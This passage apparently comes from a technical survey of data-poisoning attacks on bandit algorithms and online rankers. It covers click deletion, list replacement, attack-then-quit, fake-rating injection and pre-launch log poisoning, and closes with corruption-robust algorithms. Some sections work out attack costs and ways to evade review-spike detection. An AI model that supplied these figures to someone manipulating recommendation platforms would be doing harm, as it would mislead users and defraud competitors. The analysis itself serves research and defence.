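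The theorem also has the same weakness as Liu and Shroff's result for unknown bandit algorithms, because the outside items' recorded rates drift upwards as the attacker's estimates improve.

Zuo and colleagues expect this attack to require more click manipulation than the attacks on particular algorithms, because it can't exploit the learner's selection rule and has to allow for large errors in its estimates. But the term 4β(1) overstates the difference, because it equals 7.2 with ten items and δ = 0.05, while an attacker can delete at most one click each time the learner shows an item.

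### The attacks in simulation

Zuo and colleagues tested the attacks on PBM-UCB and CascadeUCB1 over 100,000 rounds, but they report no test of the general attack. One set of simulations used 16 items, with attractiveness drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and lists of eight. Another used 100 items, with attractiveness estimated from MovieLens film ratings, and lists of ten. They compared each attack with two simple baselines. One deletes every click on items other than the target, and the other chooses the target's companions at random and deletes every click on items outside that group.

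The baseline with companions got the target onto the list about as often as the more careful attack, but its attack cost was higher. Against PBM-UCB, the careful attack's cost was 50% lower on the synthetic data and 40% lower on MovieLens. Against CascadeUCB1, it was about 30% lower on the synthetic data and over 50% lower on MovieLens.

It isn't clear why the attack changes so many fewer clicks than the baseline. In the same simulations, the attack on PBM-UCB changed fewer clicks when the margin was wider, and the baseline, which deletes every outside click, in effect uses the widest possible margin. Part of the difference may come from outside items that are already less attractive than the whole set, since only the baseline deletes clicks on those.

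The baseline without companions failed in every comparison. Its attack cost grew in proportion to the number of rounds, as expected, but the target also rarely appeared on the list. In the cascade model, this could happen if the baseline deletes clicks without placing any, because a target low on the list then receives non-clicks from visitors who never saw it. The target's rarity is harder to explain in the position-based model, where a target with some clicks should outrank items with none.

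A later comparison in *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir, 2025) supports the main results. The attacks ran for 500,000 rounds on ten MovieLens films, with lists of three. The films' attractiveness ranged from 0.082 to 0.336, and the attacker wanted three chosen films on the list, including the least attractive. The attack made 2,927 changes against CascadeUCB1, whose regret rose from about 2,200 to 146,000, and 3,432 against PBM-UCB, whose regret rose from about 2,500 to 199,000.

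These totals are close to what the UCB rule predicts. The margin was 0.1, larger than the least attractive target's attractiveness of 0.082, so the attacker had to delete nearly every click on the seven outside films. Counting how often each learner would return to films with no recorded clicks gives about 2,700 deletions for CascadeUCB1 and 3,300 for PBM-UCB.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that the attacker has to watch the feedback and do heavy computation in every round. Their own attacks dictate the feedback at the start of the run and then stop, without seeing a genuine click. In the same setting, these attacks take 11,265 rounds against CascadeUCB1 and 12,811 against PBM-UCB, under 3% of the run in each case. The attacker controls all the feedback in those rounds, so the figures aren't directly comparable with counts of changed clicks.

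## Replacing the displayed list, and attacking early then stopping

An attacker who alters clicks on a ranked list has to know how visitors read it. Wang and colleagues avoid this by replacing entries in the list the visitor sees instead of altering the clicks. They also propose a blunter attack, attack-then-quit, in which the attacker dictates the clicks for an opening period and then stops. It works against two rankers that can't undo their early decisions.

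*Poisoning Attacks on Online Learning to Rank*, a master's thesis by Bamrara (2021), predates the paper that Wang and colleagues describe as the first study of attacks on online learning to rank. Bamrara tried two attacks on dueling bandit gradient descent and found it vulnerable to both. This older method compares its current ranking rule with a slightly altered one and moves towards whichever gets more clicks.

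### Replacing entries in a list of two

Suppose the news site shows two of its ten articles to each visitor, and visitors look at the first position with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.6. The target is again article 10, with attractiveness 0.10. Before the attack, the attacker adds three of its own articles to the site's catalogue. One is a companion with attractiveness 0.05, and the other two are fillers that nobody clicks.

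In each round, the attacker looks at the ranker's list and replaces every article except the target and the companion with a filler. The attacker needs two fillers because it may have to replace both articles in the list, and a list can't show the same article twice.

| Ranker's list | What the visitor sees | Entries replaced | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Filler, filler | 2 | 0 |
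| 1, 10 | Filler, 10 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 10, 1 | 10, filler | 1 | 0.10 |
| Companion, 10 | Companion, 10 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 10, companion | 10, companion | 0 | 0.13 |

Article 1 would attract 30% of the visitors who looked at it, but no visitor ever sees it, so the ranker records no clicks for it. In the ranker's data, the best list is article 10 followed by the companion. For lists of K items, the attacker needs K − 1 companions, all less attractive than the target, and K fillers, all less attractive than the companions. The attacker has to know this order but not the click rates.

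### Why any good ranker falls for it

Any ranker whose regret grows more slowly than T must show the best list in all but o(T) rounds. Under the attack, the best list has the target at the top. The attacker replaces entries only when the ranker shows an item from outside the set of target and companions, and each such round adds at least some minimum amount, Δ_min, to the regret. The attack cost, measured in replaced entries, is therefore at most

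K × (the ranker's regret) / Δ_min.

In the example, Δ_min is 0.13 − 0.10 = 0.03. If the fillers had attractiveness 0.04 instead of zero, Δ_min would be 0.006, so the attacker should choose fillers as unattractive as possible.

The oracle attack on single arms relies on the same argument, but that attacker has to know the arms' means to decide how much to subtract. Here the attacker doesn't need them, because visitors' lack of interest in the fillers lowers the replaced articles' click rates. Replacing articles also avoids the drift that weakens the general attacks based on estimated means, since a replaced article looks equally bad in every round. This holds exactly only if the fillers are equally attractive. Otherwise, an article's apparent attractiveness depends on which filler replaces it, and a regret guarantee for fixed click rates doesn't strictly apply.

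The argument also requires the best list to be unique. Wang and colleagues write that the general click models of Zoghi and colleagues and of Lattimore and colleagues ensure this. But both include the cascade model, in which the order of the best items doesn't matter, so an algorithm can have low regret without putting the target first.

Wang and colleagues therefore give a separate proof for CascadeUCB1, which sorts items by their UCB indices. They show that each non-target item takes first place at most about 81 × log T / gap² times. The gap is the difference in attractiveness between the target and that item, or between the target and the filler if the attacker replaces that item. The constant is too large for the bound to be useful here, because with the attractiveness values above and a million visitors, the limits for the twelve non-target items add up to about 1.7 million.

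### What the attacker needs to control

The clicks are genuine, so they always fit the click model, and the attacker doesn't need to know that model or the ranking algorithm. But the attacker must be able to change the page that the ranker sends to nearly every visitor. The browser extension that Wang and colleagues suggest changes only the pages of people who have installed it. If they make up a share q of the visitors, article 1's apparent attractiveness falls from 0.30 to (1 − q) × 0.30. It drops below the target's 0.10 only if q is more than two-thirds, and below the companion's 0.05 only if q is more than five-sixths. Between those two shares, the ranker puts the target first but keeps article 1 in second place, so the attacker has to replace article 1 for most visitors, and the number of replacements grows in proportion to T.

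The attacker also has to add its own items to the catalogue. This is easy on a marketplace where anyone can list a product, but harder on a news site that chooses its own articles.

### BatchRank and its permanent splits

Attack-then-quit targets BatchRank and TopRank, which both work for general click models. BatchRank, by Zoghi and colleagues, starts with all L items in a single batch that covers all K positions. In each round it picks the items it has observed least and shows them in random order. Every item in the batch has the same chance of appearing in each position, so the click model gives no item an advantage.

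BatchRank works in stages. It observes each item 16 × log T times, rounded up, in the first stage, and each later stage has about four times as many observations as the one before. At the end of a stage, it computes a confidence interval for each item's click rate and looks for a group of items whose lower bounds all exceed the upper bounds of the rest. If it finds one, it splits the batch, giving the better group the top positions and choosing among the rest for the positions below. Otherwise, it drops any items that are clearly too unattractive for the batch's last position. Each new batch starts at the first stage, and BatchRank never merges batches or moves an item up from a lower batch.

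In attack-then-quit, the attacker reports a click on the target whenever it is on the list and deletes all other clicks. The ranker therefore receives at most one click per list, which is possible even in the cascade model. After T_1 rounds, the attacker stops.

With 50 items, lists of five and 100,000 rounds, BatchRank observes each item 185 times in the first stage. With 185 clicks on the target and none on the others, its confidence intervals put the target's click rate above 0.90 and every other item's below 0.10. (The preprint by Wang and colleagues gives the target's lower bound as exactly 1, but this doesn't affect the result.) BatchRank splits off the target and gives it the first position. A batch with one item and one position can never split again, so the target stays there for the rest of the run, however few genuine clicks it gets.

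The attacker doesn't need to fake a click every time the target is shown. If the other items have no clicks, 47 clicks in the target's 185 showings are enough to separate the intervals. That is a click rate of about 25%, which looks much less suspicious than 100%.

However, an attacker who starts after BatchRank has dropped the target can't bring it back, and one who starts after a split has put the target in the lower batch can't get it to the top.

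### How long the attack on BatchRank has to last

Wang and colleagues set the length of the attack on BatchRank to T_1 = 16 × L × log T rounds, where L is the number of items and T is the total number of rounds. They bound the attack cost by K × T_1, where K is the list length, as if the attacker changed every entry in the click record during the attack. With 50 items, lists of five and 100,000 rounds, the attack lasts about 9,200 rounds and the cost bound is about 46,000. The attack meets the definition of success, but it takes up more than 9% of this run, compared with 0.13% of a run of ten million rounds.

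This T_1 is about K times longer than necessary because it allows one round for each observation of each item, while BatchRank observes up to K items per round. With lists of five, BatchRank finishes the first stage after about 1,850 rounds, and the attacker can stop there. If visitors follow the cascade model, the attacker deletes at most one genuine click in each of these rounds and adds one click in each of the 185 rounds that include the target. The total is at most about 2,000 changed clicks.

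### TopRank and its graph of comparisons

TopRank, by Lattimore and colleagues, stores its comparisons between items as a graph. An arrow from item j to item i means that TopRank has enough evidence to treat i as more attractive than j. There are no arrows at the start, so TopRank shows all the items in random order. Once there are arrows, the items with no arrow to any other item form the first block and take the top positions in random order. TopRank then sets that block aside and finds the next one in the same way.

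Lattimore and colleagues illustrate this with five items and four places. Suppose TopRank has concluded that item 3 is worse than item 1, and that item 5 is worse than items 2 and 3. Items 1, 2 and 4 share the first three places in random order, item 3 is fourth, and item 5 is not on the list. If TopRank later concludes that item 4 is also worse than items 2 and 3, items 4 and 5 take turns in the last place. Because an item can return to the list, Lattimore and colleagues say that TopRank is not an elimination algorithm. But TopRank never removes an arrow, so its comparisons are permanent.

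TopRank compares two items only while they are in the same block. It counts N, the number of rounds in which exactly one of them got a click, and S, item i's lead in those rounds. It adds the arrow from j to i when

S ≥ sqrt( 2N × log(c × sqrt(N) / δ) ),

where c is about 3.34 and Wang and colleagues set δ to 1/T. Under the attack, each click on the target counts as a win over every other item in the block, including those that were not on the list. After m showings of the target, S and N are both m for every pair that includes it. With 100,000 rounds, the condition holds at m = 29, and TopRank adds arrows from all the other items to the target at once.

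The target is now alone in the first block, so the ranker no longer compares it with anything and genuine clicks can't reverse its placement. TopRank can work without knowing the click model because it compares two items only while they are equally likely to appear in any given position, and that stops once one of them always appears first. Elimination algorithms can be made robust by requiring stronger evidence before each decision, but neither BatchRank nor TopRank allows for corrupted clicks.

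### Checking the formula for TopRank

The preprint by Wang and colleagues uses a sufficient number of showings, m = 4 × log(c/δ), which is about 51 in this example. TopRank initially shows the target with probability K/L per round, so the attack has to last long enough for the target to appear that often. The preprint sets

T_1 = 4 × log(c/δ) / ( K/L + (1 − sqrt(1 + 8K/L)) / 4 )

and says that this is of order (L/K) × log T. That is wrong when K/L is small. Write x for K/L. The square root is then about 1 + 4x − 8x², so the denominator is about x − x + 2x² = 2x². This makes T_1 about 2 × (L/K)² × log(c/δ), which grows with the square of L/K.

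With 50 items and lists of five, the exact formula gives a T_1 of about 3,500 rounds, although it takes only 290 rounds on average for the target to be shown 29 times. With 500 items, T_1 is about 264,000 rounds, which is longer than the 100,000-round run.

The attack doesn't need this many rounds. The proof uses a form of Hoeffding's inequality that is too loose for events as rare as the target being shown. A Chernoff bound, which is tighter for rare events, shows that 8 × (L/K) × log(c/δ) rounds are enough for the same probability of failure. That is about 1,000 rounds with 50 items and 10,000 with 500 items. The order Wang and colleagues state is therefore correct for the number of rounds the attack needs, but not for the T_1 they give.

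### The two attacks in simulation

Wang and colleagues tested both attacks with 50 items and lists of five, averaging over 10 runs. They drew each item's attractiveness uniformly between 0 and 1 and picked a suboptimal target at random. List replacement worked against CascadeUCB1, CascadeKL-UCB, BatchRank and TopRank in the cascade model, and against PBM-UCB, BatchRank and TopRank in the position-based model. The attack cost grew more slowly than the number of rounds in every case.

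BatchRank and TopRank eventually showed only the target and its companions, which left the attacker nothing to replace. But the target was then first in only about a fifth of the rounds, because the rankers showed these five items in random order. List replacement doesn't alter clicks on these items, so the rankers had to learn from genuine feedback that the target was the best of them. In the position-based model, this took TopRank almost 500 rounds and BatchRank around 60,000.

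BatchRank's stages probably explain the delay. When five items compete for five positions, the fourth stage ends at about round 15,700 and the fifth at about round 62,800. If the target's lead over the best companion is too small to detect at the end of the fourth stage, BatchRank can't act on it for another 47,000 rounds. In a run of 100,000 rounds, the target would be first only about half the time. The attacker could shorten the delay by choosing companions much less attractive than the target.

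Attack-then-quit put the target first in almost every round against both rankers. Results followed the same pattern on MovieLens, where Wang and colleagues set each film's attractiveness to the predicted probability that a random user would rate it three stars or higher.

### Why stopping early is harder against UCB

Against a UCB ranker, genuine feedback dilutes the early false clicks, as it does for single arms. Suppose the attacker ensures that article 10 gets a click each of the first 1,000 times CascadeUCB1 observes it. Once the attack stops, visitors who don't click article 10 read on, and the ranker's estimate of article 1's click rate soon returns to 0.30. After 3,500 genuine observations at a click rate of 0.10, article 10's average falls to (1,000 + 350) / 4,500 = 0.30, and it loses its lead. The attacker's benefit therefore lasts only about 3.5 times as long as the attack, so an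 attack of o(T) rounds gives a benefit that also lasts o(T) rounds.

Wang and colleagues tried two simple attacks on CascadeUCB1, CascadeKL-UCB and PBM-UCB during the first 2,000 rounds. One deleted every click on items other than the target, and the other gave the target a click whenever it appeared. Neither kept the target in first place. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also found that a version of attack-then-quit failed against CascadeUCB1, even with as much tampering as their own successful attack.

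Their attack fills all K places with targets, so the ranker gets no genuine feedback about any other item. It follows Xu and colleagues' approach for single arms and begins by suppressing everything. Let w be a click rate no higher than the attractiveness of any target, and let a be the constant in the index average + sqrt(a × log t / n), where n is the number of observations.

1. For L × a × log T / (K × w²) rounds, the attacker reports no clicks at all. The ranker works through the items in turn until every index is at or below w.
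2. The attacker then divides a shorter period into K equal parts. In each part it reports clicks for one of the targets and for nothing else. By the end, every target's average is at least w, while the other items' indices have stayed at or below it.
3. The attacker stops. With probability at least 1 − K/T, every target's index stays above w for the rest of the run, so the targets always fill the list.

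The first phase takes up about nine-tenths of the 11,265 attacked rounds in the MovieLens test. Attack-then-quit has no such phase. Once its target reaches the top, CascadeUCB1 also treats the false click there as the point where the visitor stopped reading, so it stops observing the items below. Those items keep large exploration bonuses, and the ranker tests them again when the attack ends.

The attack by Chattopadhyay and colleagues requires w to be less than 1/K, because the targets must share the clicks in the second phase. In simulation, it also worked against CascadeKL-UCB and TS-Cascade, a ranker based on Thompson sampling. The attack gives the attacker less control over the order than the attack on BatchRank, because the targets stay on the list but genuine clicks determine which of them comes first.

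## Adding fake records and poisoning the starting data

Faked feedback is common on large platforms. Apple processed over 1.3 billion App Store ratings and reviews in 2025 and blocked close to 195 million of them as fraudulent (Apple, 2026). *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that Google blocked or removed more than 292 million Maps reviews that broke its rules in the same year. Google's *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* gives a figure of 240 million for 2024. Not every review that breaks the rules is fake, and the counts leave out fake reviews that the companies missed.

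This fraud is used both to push rivals down and to promote products. Samantaray describes scammers who demand payment to remove fake one-star reviews. Zeng and colleagues cite research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in exchange for five-star reviews.

None of this shows an attacker steering a deployed bandit algorithm. Apple and Google don't say whether a bandit learns from their ratings. The papers below test their attacks only in simulation, although some simulations use real film ratings.

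### What a fake account can do

Someone with a hundred fake accounts can add ratings but can't change other users' ratings. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025, revised in 2026) therefore studies an attacker who can only add fake records, whose rewards must fall in the valid range, such as 0 to 1. Each fake record takes up one of the learner's rounds. The genuine rewards stay in the history, so the attacker has to outweigh them.

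The attack cost below is the number of fake records. (The paper weights each record by the distance between the fake reward and the arm's true mean, so a fake zero for an article with mean 0.8 costs 0.8.)

### The suppression lemma

How long does an arm stay out of use after the attacker has lowered its average? The answer depends on a parameter δ_0, which the attacker chooses and which has nothing to do with the failure probability δ. It sets the margin to 3σδ_0. Suppose the attacker adds enough fake records to bring arm i's average down to

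(target's average) − 2β(N_L) − 3σδ_0

or lower. The suppression lemma states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, UCB will not choose arm i again before round exp(N_i × δ_0²), where N_i is the number of records the learner holds for the arm.

The proof is short. Until that round, log t is less than N_i × δ_0², so arm i's exploration bonus, 3σ × sqrt(log t / N_i), is less than 3σδ_0. Arm i's index is therefore below the target's average minus 2β(N_L). Except with probability δ, the target's average doesn't fall that far later, so the target's index stays higher.

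The number of rounds an arm stays out grows exponentially with its number of records. With δ_0 = 0.2, an arm with 200 records stays out until about round 3,000, and one with 346 records stays out until after round one million.

### One large injection

The simplest attack follows directly from the lemma. The attacker waits until the learner has log T / δ_0² records for a non-target arm, rounded up, and then adds all the fake records for that arm at once. If every fake reward is the lowest possible one, r_min, and c stands for the ceiling in the lemma, the number needed is

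n_i = (average of i − c) / (c − r_min) × (log T / δ_0²),

again rounded up. An attacker who could use any number at all would need only one record per arm.

Suppose a site has a million rounds, rewards between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 and δ_0 = 0.2. A better article has mean 0.8, the target has mean 0.6, and the observed averages equal the means. The attacker waits for 346 records of the better article. If it knows the target's mean exactly, it can leave out the allowance of 2β, so the ceiling on the better article's average is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. It then adds 577 fake records with reward 0, which is (0.5 / 0.3) × 346 rounded up. A single fake record with no limit on its reward would need a reward of about −173 to have the same effect.

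If the attacker has 1,000 genuine records of the target, with ten articles and δ = 0.05, then 2β is about 0.20 and the ceiling drops to just under 0.10. The attacker now needs about 2,460 fake zeros. Uncertainty about the target has more than quadrupled the number needed, because it takes many zeros to bring an average close to zero.

### A condition that bounded rewards cannot meet

The paper's theorem on attack cost assumes that the target's mean exceeds the lowest reward by more than 3β(1) + 3σδ_0. In the example, 3β(1) is about 5.4, so the target's mean would have to be above 5.7, but the highest possible reward is 1. No bandit with these settings can satisfy the assumption, so the theorem does not apply to the case the model was designed for.

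A weaker condition is enough, namely that the ceiling is above the lowest reward in the round when the attacker injects. For a target with mean 0.6, this becomes possible once the learner has about 412 genuine records of the target.

Even the weaker condition is harder to meet than the example suggests. UCB divides its early rounds among the articles according to their indices, and by the time the better article has 346 records, the target has only about 100. The ceiling is then still below zero, and fake zeros cannot bring an average below zero. The figure of 2,460 therefore applies only if the site has another source of data on the target, such as an old log. With a smaller δ_0 of 0.06, an attacker could meet the condition during the run but would need between 15,000 and 18,000 fake zeros for each better article.

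Most of those fake records are needed only for the proof's guarantee. The formula for n_i leaves out the fact that fake records raise an arm's count as well as lowering its average. After 577 fake zeros, the better article has 923 records, which by the lemma is enough to prevent it from being chosen until about round 10^16. If the target's average stayed at exactly 0.6, 363 fake zeros would be enough to prevent this for a million rounds.

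An attacker who waits for 346 genuine records also has to add more fake ones to outweigh them. Under the same assumption, acting right after the better article's first showing would take only about 90 fake zeros.

### Small batches with pauses

A burst of several hundred one-star ratings is easy to notice. Samantaray writes that Google responds to a sudden spike in spam reviews by removing the fake ones and pausing new reviews on the business's profile. The second attack in the paper therefore adds at most f fake records at a time and waits between batches.

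The pause has to be short enough that the learner doesn't return to the arm before the next batch. After a batch, arm i stays out of use until about round

exp( ((target's average − 2β(N_L) − new average of i) / 3σ)² × N_i ),

where N_i now includes the fake records. The attacker works this out for every planned batch and takes the shortest pause that results. Suppose it knows the target's mean and adds 300 zeros to the better article in round 3,000. The article's average falls from 0.80 to 0.43, which keeps it out until about round 4,650. The 300 records themselves take up 300 rounds, so the attacker can pause for about 1,350.

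The formula makes sense only once arm i's average has fallen below the target's. Ten zeros lower the better article's average only from 0.80 to 0.78, so the schedule allows no pause. An attacker who wants long pauses therefore has to begin with a large batch, which the scheme is meant to avoid. The formula leaves out the target's own exploration bonus, which would permit short pauses early in a run.

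### Timing in the simulations

The paper tests both attacks on UCB with ten films from MovieLens, using σ = 0.5, δ_0 = 0.2 and batches of ten. Each film's mean rating sets its probability of giving a reward of 1, and the target is the least popular film. Over a million rounds, averaged across 20 runs, both attacks made the learner choose the target 99.68% of the time. Each of the nine other films needs 346 genuine showings before the attacker acts, and these showings account for nearly all of the remaining 0.32%.

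A third attacker added the same fake records at random times and, as expected, got the target chosen in only 0.02% of rounds. One or two thousand fake zeros are decisive when the best film has 346 ratings, but they hardly change its average halfway through an ordinary run, when UCB has shown it several hundred thousand times.

The result for small batches is harder to interpret. The learner never returned to a film after its first batch, even though ten zeros can't bring a film with 346 ratings below a less popular one. The batches probably followed each other with little or no break. If so, the run doesn't show whether small batches can evade a spike detector.

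The paper also tests the attack on Thompson sampling, using normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 0.05 and arm means from 0.45 to 0.90. After fewer than 18 fake records on average, the algorithm chose the target, again the worst arm, in 99.99% of a million rounds. That is about two fake records for each of the nine other arms, which had 14 genuine records each when the attacker acted. To keep the algorithm from choosing such an arm for the rest of the run, two fake records would each need a reward of roughly −10. The experiment does limit how low a fake reward can be, but that limit must be far below any reward the arms produce.

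### Genuine ratings the learner did not ask for

So far, genuine ratings have come only from users to whom the learner showed the article. The attack depends on this, because a suppressed article then gets no new genuine ratings and the fake ones stay in the majority. On a real site, people also reach the article through a search engine or a friend's link, and some of them leave ratings that dilute the fake records.

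*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* handles them with a more general version of its lemma, which also covers epsilon-greedy and other learners that pull an apparently inferior arm only a limited number of times. Write G for all the genuine records that arm i will ever receive, including those still to come. If the attacker knows the means, the number of fake records has to exceed

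(μ_i − μ_L) / (μ_L − r_min) × G.

For means of 0.8 and 0.6, the first factor is one third, so the attacker must add another fake zero for every three unsolicited ratings of the better article. If such ratings arrive in 1% of a million rounds, they add 10,000 to G and about 3,300 to the number of fake records.

The attack still formally succeeds as long as the number of unsolicited ratings grows more slowly than T. If they arrive at a steady rate, the attacker has to keep adding fake records at a steady rate too, so a site with a good search box is harder to poison than one where users see only what the learner recommends.

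### Editing yesterday's data

Many sites collect feedback during the day and update the algorithm at night. Liu and Shroff consider an attacker who gains access to the stored data just before the update. The attacker adds no records but can read the whole log before choosing which rewards to change, and can change any of them by any amount.

The attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes while ensuring that the learner will choose the target next. For epsilon-greedy, the target's average must exceed every other average by a small margin, and for UCB the same must hold for the indices. Both conditions are linear in the changes, so standard quadratic programming software finds the best attack quickly.

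The solution mostly raises the target's rewards, unlike an attack during a run, where lowering the better arm takes less total change because the learner soon stops pulling it. Suppose the log has 900 visits to article 1, with an average profit of 0.30, and 100 visits to the target, with an average of 0.10. To close the gap of 0.20 with the smallest sum of squared changes, the attacker raises every reward of the target by 0.18 and lowers every reward of article 1 by 0.02. The sum is 3.6, compared with 36 for lowering article 1 alone. It is smaller because the target has few records in a finished log, so moving its average means changing fewer rewards.

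Liu and Shroff tested the attack on logs of 1,000 rounds with five arms and σ = 0.1. The target had mean 0 and the other means were random numbers between 0 and 1. All 1,000 trials succeeded. Measured by the square root of the sum of squares, the changes amounted to less than 10% of the rewards for epsilon-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling. UCB probably needs the smallest changes because it keeps choosing the arm with the highest index until that index falls to the level of the others. Its indices are therefore nearly equal by the end of the log, and a small change to the rewards is enough to put the target ahead.

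The figure for Thompson sampling is too low for the usual version. Liu and Shroff's learner divides each average by σ² before drawing its random values, but it doesn't widen the spread of the draws to match. With σ = 0.1, this magnifies the differences between arms a hundredfold. The learner therefore hardly explores, and a tiny lead for the target satisfies the attacker's condition. With a correctly scaled learner, the target would need a lead a hundred times larger.

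The attack guarantees only the next choice. If the site keeps the same policy until the following night, that choice can apply to a whole day of visitors. The day's genuine feedback then starts to correct the averages, and the attacker has to repeat the attack.

### A poisoned start that has to last

Zeng and colleagues ask what an attacker must do if it can intervene only once, before the site goes live. Their learner starts from a log with a few genuine records for each arm. The attacker sees this log, knows the algorithm and T, and adds as many fake records as it likes, each with a valid reward. The attack succeeds if, with high probability, the learner chooses the target in every round after launch.

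The attack sets a height h above the lowest reward and ensures that the target's average stays above h until the end and that the index of every other arm stays at about h or below.

If the target's genuine rewards are well above the lowest possible value, they keep its average up without any fake records. The attacker then only has to suppress the other arms, which takes a number of fake records of order L log T. The earlier estimate of about 90 fake zeros for an article with a single genuine record is an example.

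To use suppression alone, though, the attacker has to be sure that the target is good enough. Zeng and colleagues judge this by the target's average in the genuine log minus 2β. With five genuine records, 2β is nearly 2, so even a perfect average gives an estimate of zero. For the site with ten articles and a million rounds, a target with mean 0.6 needs about 120 genuine records before the attacker can rely on suppression alone. With fewer, the attacker must also add favourable records for the target, and with only a handful, the attack needs as many fake records as it would for a worthless target.

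### A target at the bottom of the range

A target whose mean reward is the lowest possible can't win by suppression, just as deleting clicks can't promote an article that nobody clicks. The attacker has to supply the target's good ratings, and they must outlast almost T genuine bad ones. With R for the width of the reward range, holding the average at height h over T rounds takes about T × h / R perfect ratings. Every other arm needs enough records at the lowest reward for its exploration bonus to fit under the same height, which is 9σ² log T / h² of them. The total is about

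T × h / R + (L − 1) × 9σ² log T / h².

Raising the height h by 1% adds 1% to the first term, the target's fake records, and cuts the second term, the other arms' fake records, by about 2%. The total is therefore smallest when the target gets twice as many fake records as all the other arms together. This minimum grows like T^(2/3) × (L log T)^(1/3).

For ten articles, σ = 0.5, rewards between 0 and 1 and a million rounds, the best height is 0.082. The attacker adds about 82,400 perfect ratings for the target and about 4,600 zeros for each of the other nine articles, about 123,600 records in all. Zeng and colleagues' exact formulas, which keep the smaller terms, give about 126,000. The attack counts as successful because T^(2/3) grows more slowly than T, but one record in eight is fake. With a billion rounds, the share would be 1.4%.

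No attacker can do noticeably better when T is large. In the last round, the fake ratings for the target are mixed with almost T genuine ones, which limits how high its index can be. Every other arm's average is at least the lowest reward, so the arm needs a minimum number of records to make its bonus small enough to keep its index below the target's. Any successful attack on UCB must therefore include the records counted by both terms of the formula, and one that comes close to the minimum must put about two thirds of its records on the target.

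The two-to-one split also appears in the attack on Thompson sampling, whose uncertainty about an arm shrinks with the number of records in the same way as UCB's bonus. Epsilon-greedy is different because its random exploration does not depend on those records. The fake zeros for an arm only need to outweigh the genuine rewards from exploration, so their number is proportional to 1/h instead of 1/h². Half of the fake records then go to the target, and the total grows only like sqrt(T × L × log T) if the exploration probability is L/t. With ten arms, a million rounds and a log that the attacker writes entirely, the total is about 31,000 records.

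Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on UCB with films from MovieLens, counting ratings of four or more as 1 and lower ratings as 0. The target was *Glitter*, for which 11 of 669 ratings were four or more. The competitors were the most frequently rated films, and the learner began with five genuine records of each film. In every run, the learner chose *Glitter* in every round after launch. As T grew, the number of fake records approached the predicted minimum, and *Glitter*'s share of those records approached two thirds.

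For comparison, Zeng and colleagues tested an attacker who stays for the whole run and sets every non-target reward to zero. With ten films and a million rounds, the learner still chose other films in nearly half of the rounds. The UCB rule predicts about 48% for a target with a mean of 0.016. Zeng and colleagues count every round with a non-target film towards this attacker's cost, including rounds where the genuine rating was already zero, so the cost comparison somewhat favours the new attack.

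A bigger problem is that the poisoned log would look suspicious. It contains 50 genuine records for the ten films and well over 100,000 fake ones, most of them perfect ratings for a film that almost nobody likes. Zeng and colleagues assume that the learner trusts all of these records, and leave filtering and auditing to later work.

Zeng and colleagues' cost formulas also assume a small genuine log. A larger log would make every average harder for the attacker to move, but it would also shrink the other arms' exploration bonuses, which is a main reason the attacker adds fake zeros. They don't determine which effect is stronger, or how that depends on which arms the genuine records belong to.

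## Bandit algorithms built to tolerate corrupted rewards

Deleting a few hundred clicks can mislead UCB for a million rounds because UCB treats every reward as genuine. A learner can instead assume that an adversary may have changed the rewards by up to a total of C, the corruption budget, and draw a conclusion only when it has enough data that a change of this size could not reverse it. Lykouris and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018, for rewards between 0 and 1 and an adversary that chooses its changes before the learner draws an arm. The aim is regret that stays near log T when C is zero and rises slowly as C grows.

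### Wider confidence intervals

The starting point is active arm elimination. The learner pulls the remaining arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its average reward is below another arm's by more than the sum of their confidence widths. After n pulls of each arm, the width is sqrt(log(2LT/δ) / n), where δ is the accepted probability of failure.

On the ten-article site, article 1 has a click rate of 0.30 and a runner-up has a click rate of 0.18. With a million visitors and δ = 0.05, the learner needs to show each article about 5,500 times before it drops the runner-up. If an adversary deletes all of article 1's clicks from the start, the learner instead drops article 1 after about 2,450 showings and never shows it again. The attack requires deleting about 730 clicks.

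Changes totalling C can move an average of n rewards by at most C/n. A learner that knows C can therefore add C/n to each width, and then the adversary can no longer get the best arm dropped, except with probability δ. Lykouris and colleagues bound the regret of this version at order

sum over inferior arms of (log(LT/δ) + C) / Δ_i,

where Δ_i is again the distance from the best arm's mean.

The corruption term is smaller than this suggests. The allowance C/n shrinks to a fraction of Δ_i after order C/Δ_i pulls, and each of these pulls adds Δ_i to the regret, so the corruption adds only order C per arm, or L × C in all. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang and colleagues (a different Wang from the one who studied ranking attacks) prove this and present it as an improvement, but Lykouris and colleagues had already remarked that the gap can be dropped from the corruption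 term.

The learner incurs most of this loss even when nobody tampers with the rewards. With C set to 1,000, it shows the runner-up about 29,400 times instead of 5,500 before dropping it.

### Layers that run at different rates

To avoid that loss on clean data, Lykouris and colleagues run a fast and a slow copy of the elimination algorithm. In each round the learner picks the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The adversary must commit its changes before this draw, so on average only a fraction 1/C of them, about one in total, reach the slow copy. The slow copy therefore needs only a slightly wider confidence interval. Whenever the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too.

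If the learner doesn't know the total corruption C, it runs about log₂ T copies of the algorithm, called layers, and picks layer j with probability 2^(−j) each round. For C = 1,000, layer 10 runs in about one round in 1,024, so it receives less than one unit of corruption on average. When a layer eliminates an arm, all faster layers drop it too. This lets the slow layers eventually correct errors that corrupted feedback causes in the fast layers, which choose well when feedback is clean.

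"Eventually" can be a long time. Until layer 10 drops article 10, the faster layers may show it to almost everyone. With the published widths, layer 10 needs roughly 3,000 showings of each article to detect a difference of 0.20. At one round in 1,024, that takes about 30 million rounds. In general the wait is of order L × C × log T / Δ_i² rounds, each losing Δ_i. With the extra logarithms needed for a high-probability guarantee, the regret is at most of order

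sum over inferior arms of (L × C × log(LT/δ) + log T) × log(LT/δ) / Δ_i.

When C = 0, this is a factor of log T above UCB's regret.

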